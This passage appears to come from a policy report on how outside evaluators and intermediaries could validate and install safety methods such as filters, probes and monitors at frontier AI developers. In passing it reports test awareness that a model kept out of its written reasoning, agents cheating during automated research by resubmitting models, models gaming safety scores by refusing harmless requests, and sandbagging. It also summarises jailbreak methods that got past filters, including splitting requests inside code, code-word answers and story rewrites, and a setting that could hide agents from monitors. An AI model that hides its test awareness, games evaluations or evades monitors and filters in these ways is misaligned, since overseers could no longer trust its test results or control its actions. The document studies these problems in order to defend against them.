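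### Levels of access

Developers that agree to help can offer very different kinds of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access by what outsiders can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. Generous access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another, since an evaluator with only a week, for example, can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents. The paper is about testing models for dangerous abilities, but most of its distinctions apply equally well to testing safety methods.

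Anyone with an account can send text to a model through its public interface and read the answers. This access is enough to validate a filter that a customer would put around the model, such as one that stops an agent from emailing passwords, because the customer would use the same interface and the test conditions are therefore close to the real ones. Public access isn't enough to validate refusal training. The developer may run its own filters, and an outsider who gets a refusal often can't tell whether it came from the model or a filter. Limits on the number of requests can also keep outsiders from collecting enough data for a firm conclusion.

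Developers sometimes give selected outsiders a checkpoint before release. The outsiders can validate a behavioural test, such as Apollo Research's tests for covert actions, early enough for the results to affect the release, but they usually have little time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

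Testing earlier checkpoints can reveal behavior that no longer shows in the final one. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) warns that a model might reason openly about gaming its training halfway through, then stop mentioning it without giving up the aim. The developer could start with little effort by running outside testers' tests on its own checkpoints and returning the transcripts. Letting the testers query the checkpoints directly would be better, because they could follow up on odd results.

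Outsiders can't validate a repair to the training data with checkpoints alone. They might see that a model started to scheme between two checkpoints without knowing whether one bad dataset caused it or hundreds of training tasks each contributed slightly. Apollo suggests sharing only the data used between two such checkpoints, or practising on an old training run whose secrets have lost most of their value.

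Another option is to give outsiders a version of the model with reduced safeguards, such as one that never had refusal training. They could then check whether the developer's data filtering had worked. If the ordinary model won't answer a question about a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge or just be refusing. A model without refusal training will usually try to answer, so a wrong answer is better evidence of ignorance. But outsiders still couldn't tell whether the ignorance would survive retraining, as it did in the most impressive result in *Deep Ignorance*. Such a model is also dangerous to share, since a dishonest evaluator could use it to plan an attack.

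Internal scores and documentation help outsiders validate a developer's filters. A filter typically gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. Someone who sees only whether a message got through can't tell whether an attack scored just below the threshold or far below it. With the scores and a sample of ordinary traffic, they can estimate how many more attacks a stricter threshold would stop and how many harmless messages it would block. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes such scores, along with details of how their safeguards work and where they had failed.

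A developer can also share the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. Researchers can use these to see how close the model came to a rare answer without sampling thousands of responses, but the probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design. Neither kind of score is enough to validate the probe.

Outsiders need access to the model's internal activations to test the probe, and they need to retrain the model to test resistance to retraining. Having the weights would allow both, but the developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and offer both functions through an interface. Outsiders could then repeat the attack from *Deep Ignorance* on a frontier model, or check whether the probe still works in long conversations and in Portuguese.

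This kind of access matters more now that some models recognise tests. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the AI auditing nonprofit AVERI, notes that the anti-scheming researchers had to edit o3's reasoning to measure the effect of test awareness, which an ordinary customer can't do. Even the written reasoning can be incomplete. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internals and found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5 percent of cases, but the model mentioned a test in only 0.8 percent.

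Anthropic's own figures support Apollo's argument, though Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits when developers give evaluators more access. Apollo also proposes a less intrusive alternative to sharing weights, in which a developer that has built a way to suppress a model's awareness of tests lets outside evaluators switch it on. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted full access to the internals of a closed model. They thought developers could already safely offer probabilities, filter scores and retraining on the evaluators' own data.

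A complete copy of the model isn't enough to validate a monitor for the agents a developer uses internally, because the monitor's performance depends on which agents it watches, what it can read and who responds to its warnings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that an evaluator working inside Anthropic found that changing one setting could hide an agent's activity from the company's monitors. It also cites METR's finding that monitors caught 80 percent of bad behaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning, and 52 percent when they couldn't. Outsiders who test a monitor without access to the agents' reasoning may therefore underrate it.

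Access to live internal systems solves these problems, but outsiders still can't use it to validate a new filter for training data. That requires training one large model with the filter and another without it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with small ones. Only the developer can decide to commit the computing power. It might agree to try the filter on a smaller model from the same family, which would at least use the right data and training process.

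### What would an embedded assessment involve?

Charnock and Williams wrote their paper at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, and published it in September 2026. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have much the same access that employees have to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly committed to hosting such assessments. The paper focuses on risks from the developer's own use of AI, such as an agent escaping its test environment or sabotaging research.

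The main benefit of working on site is deeper access with better security. An evaluator in the developer's office can use a company laptop in a locked room, under supervision. A remote evaluator needs login details that work over the internet, which attackers can steal.

The other four benefits come largely from having evaluators at the company. Evaluators can examine risks that depend on how the company's systems fit together. They can ask an engineer what a log entry means, then request more data if the answer surprises them. They may find weaknesses before these cause an incident, and can test proposed repairs under realistic conditions. If something goes wrong, people who already know the systems and have signed the necessary agreements can start investigating at once.

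Access also carries serious risks. An evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unreleased model or learn how the company trains its agents. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. Senior US bank examiners face a similar restriction and must wait a year before taking a paid job at certain banks they have supervised.

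A report may also embarrass the company or end up in court. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them. Hosting evaluators also takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, and few organisations have people qualified to do the evaluations.

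Developers and evaluators would have to settle seven questions before starting. The table gives the main options and what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| Design question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, model alignment, other areas | At least the first three |
| How do they gather information? | Internal systems, interviews and meetings, documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
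| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they have enough evidence, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or major change |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance, and leave editorial control with the evaluators |
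| What becomes public? | Nothing, a notice that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, from which the developer can remove only sensitive information |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, the government | A named senior employee, then the board, with the government as a later addition |

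Several of these choices trade rigour against a developer's willingness to take part. A fixed visit is easy to plan for, but evaluators may run out of time just as they find something interesting, and the results go out of date as the company changes its systems. Continuous presence avoids both problems, but evaluators who spend years with the same colleagues may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that someone from the evaluators' organisation who doesn't work at the developer should periodically review the findings.

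An exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of a report, might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public would then mostly see the reports that companies liked. The recommended terms give the developer no veto and require it to explain which of the evaluators' suggestions it will adopt and why it rejects the others.

Charnock and colleagues think that the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks. They may well be right about monitoring, because nobody can check from outside whether a monitor covers all of a company's agents. There is less evidence for continuous assessment. Only two embedded assessments had taken place when they wrote, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, and both were short. The paper also draws on older industries such as nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant. But a plant's owner can't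 remove those inspectors, whereas an AI developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily could decline to renew the arrangement.

### Judging a method and installing one

Embedded evaluators could do much of the validation that an intermediary needs. Charnock and colleagues want them to test new alignment techniques before a developer relies on them, using the same tools as the developer's senior alignment researchers. They also want evaluators to ask those researchers whether today's techniques will still work in three, six and twelve months. But their paper is only about judging a developer's methods and practices, and doesn't discuss how an outsider would get a new method into use.

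Judging the probe would take quite different kinds of access from installing it. An outsider could judge it using a fixed copy of the model and a sample of recorded conversations. They would need to read the model's internal numbers but wouldn't have to change anything that customers use.

Installing it requires changing the software that runs the model for customers. A training method such as inoculation prompting would require changes to the training process, where a mistake could waste an expensive run. Developers have good reason to let outsiders inspect these systems long before allowing them to make changes.

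The security rules for embedded assessments would also hinder an intermediary that was installing a probe. An evaluator needs to take away little more than findings, but an intermediary would also want to take away what it had learned about making the probe work, so that it could help the next developer. Apollo's paper on training runs distinguishes training data, which is mostly valuable in bulk and can be protected by limiting how much leaves the company's computers, from clever details of a training method, which may be short enough for a visitor to remember. An intermediary's contract would have to specify which technical lessons it could reuse elsewhere, whereas a contract for an assessment could forbid any reuse.

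Installing a probe doesn't always require giving the intermediary more access, though. The intermediary could supply the code, instructions and tests, and the developer's engineers could install the probe themselves. The intermediary might then never see the model, but it would have to rely on the developer's account of whether the probe worked, and the developer would need engineers with time to do the work.

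## How much engineering does adoption take, and who has the staff?

A developer that installs an outside method itself has to spare engineers for the job. Anthropic has described this kind of engineering in unusual detail in two papers, published a year apart, on a method called Constitutional Classifiers. The company developed the method in-house, so it didn't have to negotiate access or win over a client. A method from outside would therefore probably take at least as much effort.

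### Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to product

Constitutional Classifiers are language models that screen another model's requests and answers for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of rules that allow some content, such as explaining the properties of household chemicals, and forbid other content, such as explaining how to purify restricted ones. A model without refusal training then writes many requests and answers of both kinds. Anthropic translates and rewords these, disguises some using known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the result. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

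*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a prototype. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

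The team then rebuilt the filters on a smaller model, greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds for blocking. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. These figures apply only to rules about chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's wider rules, it refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

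People first attacked the improved version in a public test in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it withstood 339 participants for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four had got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the old design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long piece of code and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also get the model to answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked innocent to a filter that hadn't seen the request.

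They first tried a filter that reads the request and the answer together. It was harder to fool but used 50 percent more compute than the old pair of filters. They then put a smaller filter in front, which passed only about 10 percent of traffic to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller filter with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers the model has already computed while answering. In their example for an open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

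The probe took little compute to run but some care to train. The training labels mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but the probe scores each word. A harmful exchange may begin exactly like a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a fifty-fifty guess on that shared beginning. The team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger it, and gave most weight in training to the places with the highest scores for harm. Each change helped, and combining them worked best.

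The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The last column is based on an assumed 100 million requests a day.

| Design | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of traffic refused | Refusals per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 73,000 |
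| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 38,000 |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 36,000 |
| Probe, then filter and probe together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 50,000 |

The clearest gain is in compute. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7 percent for the 2025 version.

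The improvement in wrongly refused requests is smaller than it first appears. At 100 million requests a day, nearly all harmless, the prototype would refuse about 44 million. The improved 2025 version would add about 380,000 refusals to those the model already makes, and the 2026 system would refuse 50,000. Anthropic calls the change from 0.38 to 0.05 percent an 87 percent drop, but the two figures were measured differently. The 0.38 percent represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant. The 0.05 percent comes from a month in which the new system ran in the background on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the 2026 paper's comparison, refusals fell from 73,000 to 50,000 a day, and both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

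The gain in robustness is plausible but uncertain. If the final system had been as weak as the old filters, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between rounds. Encouragingly, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. But experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version before it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

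### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind met different problems when it built probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short requests and tested them on the kinds of input that users send, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The existing designs failed badly on these long prompts. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole input missed 99 percent of the attacks, because a short harmful request barely changes the average over a large amount of code. A probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily missed 88 percent. Probes that use the highest score anywhere in the input catch the attacks, but a long input has many chances to produce one high score by accident, and one such probe flagged 82 percent of harmless long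 prompts.

The team chose a design that takes averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless long prompts. Training the older design on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much, partly because the data no longer fitted in the memory of Google's AI chips.

Kramár and colleagues also adapted how they scored errors to real traffic, where attacks are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms would affect far more ordinary users than attackers. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Even so, the chosen probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding requests in the test, which would be 700,000 in 100 million. That is too many to refuse outright, so it helps to pass doubtful cases to a language model. When the language model checked fewer than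 10 percent of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either one alone. These rates come from a research test and may differ for the version in Google's products.

Determined attackers can still evade detection. When another model rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story, the chosen probe missed 42 percent of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, missed 21 percent. Google nevertheless adopted the research, putting probes informed by it into Gemini's user-facing products.

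The hypothetical university group from the first section would probably have had the same problem with long inputs, and would have needed very long test data or a developer's warning to discover it. An intermediary that had already helped one company with probes could pass that warning on to everyone else.

### What the projects needed

People who can train and test language models were the most obvious need, but they were a minority. The 2026 Anthropic paper has 29 authors. Six did the core work on the probes and filters, and 14, including two of those six, worked on the infrastructure. The Gemini paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgements list 15 other people who added the probes to Google's products. In both projects, about twice as many people worked on getting the method into the product as on the method itself.

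The infrastructure engineers had to make the filters score an answer while the model was still writing it, without a noticeable delay. Small mistakes in this software can let flagged text through. While outsiders were attacking the prototype, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the system was actually releasing up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. The Anthropic projects also needed specialists in weapons risks to help define the forbidden content, people to run the bounty programme, and staff to monitor the filters on live traffic.

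The equipment included the frontier model itself, a version of it without refusal training, samples of real traffic with personal details removed, and enough chips to run all this repeatedly. The Gemini team reduced the need for chips by running the model once and saving its internal activations to disk. It could then train probes on a single small machine and test them on ordinary processors. A developer could do the same for visiting researchers, who could then try hundreds of probe designs with hardly any computing power of their own. The saved activations would still have to stay on the developer's premises.

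The work continues after launch because each new model can change the balance between safety and convenience. The 0.05 percent measured on an earlier model didn't carry over to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, the next version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

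Anthropic responded to such pressure in the month before Fable 5's launch by transferring staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers as it prepared the model's safeguards. An outside body can't easily do that for a client at a month's notice.

### Who has these people?

The candidates differ greatly in size. Transluce and FAR.AI are nonprofits that do technical research on AI safety. The figures below are mostly from 2024 and 2025, so they give only a rough idea of scale. A dash means a figure is missing.

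| Body | Main funder | Technical staff | Budget | Compute | Relevant engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | UK government | Over 100 (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) | Priority access to public supercomputers | Helped train the models in *Deep Ignorance*; attacked versions of Anthropic's filters |
| CAISI | US government | — | Up to $10 million (fiscal year 2024) | — | Attacked versions of Anthropic's filters |
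| FMF | Member companies | — | — | — | — |
| METR | Donations | — | About $17 million from one grant, over several years (2024) | — | Measured how well monitors catch misbehaving agents |
| Apollo Research | Mostly grants (2024) | — | — | — | Built tests and training environments for the anti-scheming study |
| Transluce | Donations (2025) | — | — | — | Builds software for examining how AI systems behave |
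| FAR.AI | Grants and donations (2025) | — | — | — | Attacked versions of Anthropic's filters |

UK AISI is the only intermediary that clearly has enough technical staff to take on several methods at once. Even there, a project with as many people as the 2026 Anthropic paper would occupy more than a quarter of the technical staff. But an intermediary wouldn't need that many people, because a developer's own engineers will almost always make the changes to its live systems. The research cores of the two projects had six and seven people. A team of about that size, which a well-funded nonprofit could support, could plausibly bring one method to the point where a developer's engineers take over.

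A large staff may still lack the right skills. Most of the engineering in the table is testing and attacking models. That experience helps with validation, but someone who is good at breaking filters may never have built one that has to respond within a fraction of a second.

Such engineers are hard to recruit because AI companies pay them more. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The top of that range was worth less than $200,000, while Anthropic's advertised salaries for research engineers in San Francisco commonly started at around $300,000, excluding shares. Some people accept lower pay for public service or independence, and UK AISI has evidently found many of them. Engineers who have run safeguards on live traffic are scarcer, because only a few companies have such traffic, and those companies also pay the most.

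### Can AI agents do the work?

The shortage would also ease if adoption needed fewer engineers. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) described progress in alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers" and reported that AI agents had outperformed people on one open research problem. Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

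For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a separate monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents shared their results and built on each other's methods. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions.

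The score was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model went from 60 to 80 percent on a test, it closed half of the gap to a perfect score. Each problem had three to five tests whose scores were multiplied together, so an agent got zero for the whole problem if its method brought no improvement on one of them. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

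For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and mostly to simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. The gains varied a lot between problems. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic, but on sycophancy the best method in the main run closed only about 26 percent.

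The winning method for reducing deception shows that the agents could handle subtle side effects. A model that learns to ignore pressure to lie may also learn to ignore legitimate instructions, or to contradict everything it reads. The agent therefore trained the model on pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

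For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from the human ideas didn't improve their results.

The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field. The study is better evidence that persistent trial and error is now cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, against $150 for a researcher, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the chips.

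### Tests on larger models

The team also ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger open-weight models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Here the agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, and they improved both models on all ten. Each agent had eight H100 chips, so a week's run could use about 16,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $32,000, compared with about $8,000 in agent fees at the earlier rate. Computing power can therefore replace salaries as the main expense.

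These runs had the same problem as Anthropic's filters. Many of the highest-scoring versions of the 32-billion-parameter model had become safer by refusing harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and rejected any version that refused measurably more of these requests than the original model. Without this check, the agents would have delivered a model that looked much safer but annoyed its users. The check was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections.

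The most relevant test for developers used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. A slightly less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only around 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The researchers also did not check whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a product would normally go through.

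The agents' work was also limited by the quality of their tests. When one group worked on a single test for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document hijack the model, it closed 71 percent of the gap on that test. On two related tests it closed 2 percent and minus 12 percent, meaning the model got worse on the second. Only 2.4 percent of the agents' methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The monitoring caught these cases, but more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

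### Would cheaper engineering make an intermediary unnecessary?

AI agents make an intermediary easier to staff. With them, a handful of people could rebuild a published method, try it on several open-weight models and find its obvious failures in a few days. Low pay would matter less if the intermediary needed ten excellent engineers instead of fifty. It would need more money for chips, but donors and governments may find that easier to provide than salaries that compete with Anthropic's.

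But developers have the same agents, often earlier, and can run them on their own models. If a company can test an outside paper's method over a weekend for a few thousand dollars, it has less reason to wait for someone else's version. So even if agents made an intermediary affordable, it would lose much of its purpose if it mainly offered engineering.

The parts of the job where agents have saved less labor mostly involve deciding what counts as success. Someone has to notice that a probe fails on million-token prompts, or that a model seems safer only because it has become less helpful, and then build a test for the problem. An intermediary that worked with several developers could collect such failures and turn them into tests that every developer runs.

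Faster engineering may also increase the demand for this work. When each method took months to try, developers could reasonably ignore most outside research. If agents produce hundreds of promising methods a month, developers will need a reliable way to tell which ones are worth using in a real training run. That requires a fairly small staff with unusually good judgement and access to frontier models.

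## Could the UK AI Security Institute do the job?

UK AISI is an obvious candidate because it has a large technical staff and regular access to frontier models. It tests developers' safeguards by attacking them, publishes evaluation software and funds outside research. In October 2026 it began a programme on technical best practice for developers. Developers have fixed many of the weaknesses it found, but cases in which a developer adopted an outside research method with AISI's help are much harder to find.

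### A research body without legal powers

UK AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its aims include developing and testing ways to reduce AI's risks, and working with developers to influence how they build AI. It could therefore help carry safety research into developers' practice without a new mission, although this would take staff time away from testing.

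The institute can't order a company to do anything, and no UK law requires developers to submit models before release. The institute's director said developers submitted them because they wanted insight into any dangers in their software (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive,' UK institute*). That is a good reason to accept a free test, but a weaker one to adopt a new method, which takes up the company's own engineers' time and may slow its product down.

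The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give early access to models, disclose incidents, or act when the government's assessment of a model differs from their own. The committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework.

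Such powers would help more with testing models than with getting safety research into developers' practice. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it could hardly make its engineers spend months getting an outside researcher's probe to work. The committee also notes that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

### Attacking safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

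In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of its products. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and continued through both launches.

OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and its internal rules on biological misuse. UK AISI could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off selected protections so that the testers could attack one part of the system at a time, and suspended its usual bans on suspicious accounts. Ordinary attackers have none of these advantages, and some of the weaknesses would have been much harder for them to find.

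The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again, sometimes in a test set-up that OpenAI had built in response to earlier results. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. These led OpenAI to change the product's software, correct how it enforced its policies and give some classifiers extra training. OpenAI also fixed settings that had let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Tests of the model alone would probably have missed those settings, but UK AISI was testing the whole product.

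OpenAI also used some of UK AISI's attacks, a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system, to measure its improvements. A developer can rerun a set like this on its next model.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on Constitutional Classifiers and credits the findings to the two institutes jointly. The institutes tested several versions of the classifiers before Anthropic released them with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing after the release. Anthropic gave the institutes models with every level of protection from none to full, details of the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores. The teams were in touch daily during critical phases.

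Some of the weaknesses arose because false information in the text being checked could mislead the classifiers. Others let through harmful requests that were disguised or split up among harmless text. The testers also built software that improved a weak attack step by step until it became a universal jailbreak. Anthropic patched the first kind of weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. After another universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack, not similar ones. The new structure may have been a forerunner of the 2026 design by Cunningham and colleagues, in which a filter checks the request and the answer together.

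Neither company says how long individual repairs took. OpenAI did fix a serious flaw in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but CAISI had found that one.

Both accounts come from the companies, which had reason to present a success, and neither compares how often the same attacks worked before and after the repairs. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. By the end, evading the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. OpenAI had also arranged more than 5,000 hours of other testing, so UK AISI deserves only part of the credit. The safeguards could still be broken. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

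Of the five functions, UK AISI mainly performed validation here, while keeping the secrets of two rival developers. It must also have learned a lot in the weekly meetings about what developers need. There is good evidence that the developers adopted changes, but these were their own repairs to safeguards they had invented themselves. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the work, informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems. AISI can achieve both without bringing in a method from elsewhere.

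The access also suited attacks on filters better than tests of new methods. Neither company mentions letting UK AISI retrain a model or read the numbers inside it, and testing the university group's probe would have required reading those numbers. UK AISI may well have the skills for such a test, as it has worked since 2025 on white-box control, which uses a model's internals to detect or prevent bad behaviour. By July 2026 it was also attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, which suggests that its access has grown.

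### Research that compares methods

Some of UK AISI's research is close to the validation an intermediary would do. In December 2025, it reported a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The comparison used an auditing game, where one side hides a behaviour in a model and the other side looks for it. A developer's safety team has little reason to run such a comparison for everyone else's benefit.

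In October 2026, the institute tested data filtering on open-weight protein models. *Deep Ignorance*, which UK AISI researchers co-wrote, had found that language models trained on filtered data resisted extensive retraining. Filtering the protein models' data selectively removed dangerous abilities, but the benefit didn't necessarily survive further training. Anyone planning to apply the language-model result to biology models would benefit from knowing this early.

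Developers can use these studies to decide which methods are worth their time, but it is unclear whether any developer has changed its practice because of them. UK AISI would also need a company's help to repeat the work on a closed frontier model.

### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

UK AISI made Inspect, its software for evaluating language models, open-source in April 2024. Inspect handles the routine parts of a test, such as managing prompts, giving the model tools, running multi-turn conversations and having one model grade another's answers. UK AISI has since added dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for isolating agents, and Inspect Scout, which helps researchers analyse transcripts.

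In June 2026 UK AISI published the Engineering Playbook, a guide to its evaluation platform with links to the code where that is public. The guide divides the platform into five layers. Its intended readers range from a single researcher running a first evaluation to an organisation starting from nothing. A month later the guide featured at a meeting in Seoul of an international network of government institutes, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

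Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use Inspect. They think it could become the standard for AI developers too. Adoption is therefore well documented among organisations that test models, but less so among those that build them.

Inspect and the Playbook perform two of the five functions, engineering and handover, with few resources. If a university group writes its test in Inspect, an institute in Japan and a nonprofit in California can both run it without rebuilding it, and compare their results. A developer that uses Inspect could also run the test on an unreleased model without sharing the model.

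But Inspect is testing software. It could test whether a model makes fewer false statements after a developer installs the probe, but the developer would need other software to run the probe on live traffic. To help with that, UK AISI would have to build a different kind of tool, and its engineers would need to know how developers serve their models.

### Grants and research agreements

UK AISI also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project announced a first group of 60 projects in February 2026, when new partners brought the total funding to £27 million. If the first group received all of it, the average would be £450,000 per project, far more than a CTSA hub's pilot grants. An earlier programme for research on systemic AI safety awarded grants of up to £200,000 to 20 recipients.

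Grants come before any of the five functions, because they produce the results that somebody may later translate. UK AISI could learn what developers need by letting them suggest questions for the grants, and it could pay successful applicants to make their code usable. There is no record yet of developers adopting work from the Alignment Project's first group, but ten months is too short to expect much. A greater worry is that in a few years the institute may have 60 sets of findings and nobody whose job is to take the best ones to a developer.

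The institute's research agreement with Google DeepMind might help. It is a memorandum of understanding, announced in December 2025, that expands an existing collaboration. Such memoranda typically state what both sides intend to do without binding them. Joint research could in principle involve all five functions, from choosing a problem that matters to the company to leaving its engineers with working code. It is unclear whether anything in Gemini has changed as a result. The institute also announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, but much of that work is testing too. It covers dangerous capabilities, tests of safeguards and research on society's resilience.

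UK AISI has also published research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Their October 2025 study found that attackers may be able to poison a model's training data more easily than researchers had believed. The study mainly identified a threat that developers should defend against. A joint project that tested a defence, and then followed its adoption in model training, would come much closer to carrying research into developers' practice.

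### Best practice for developers

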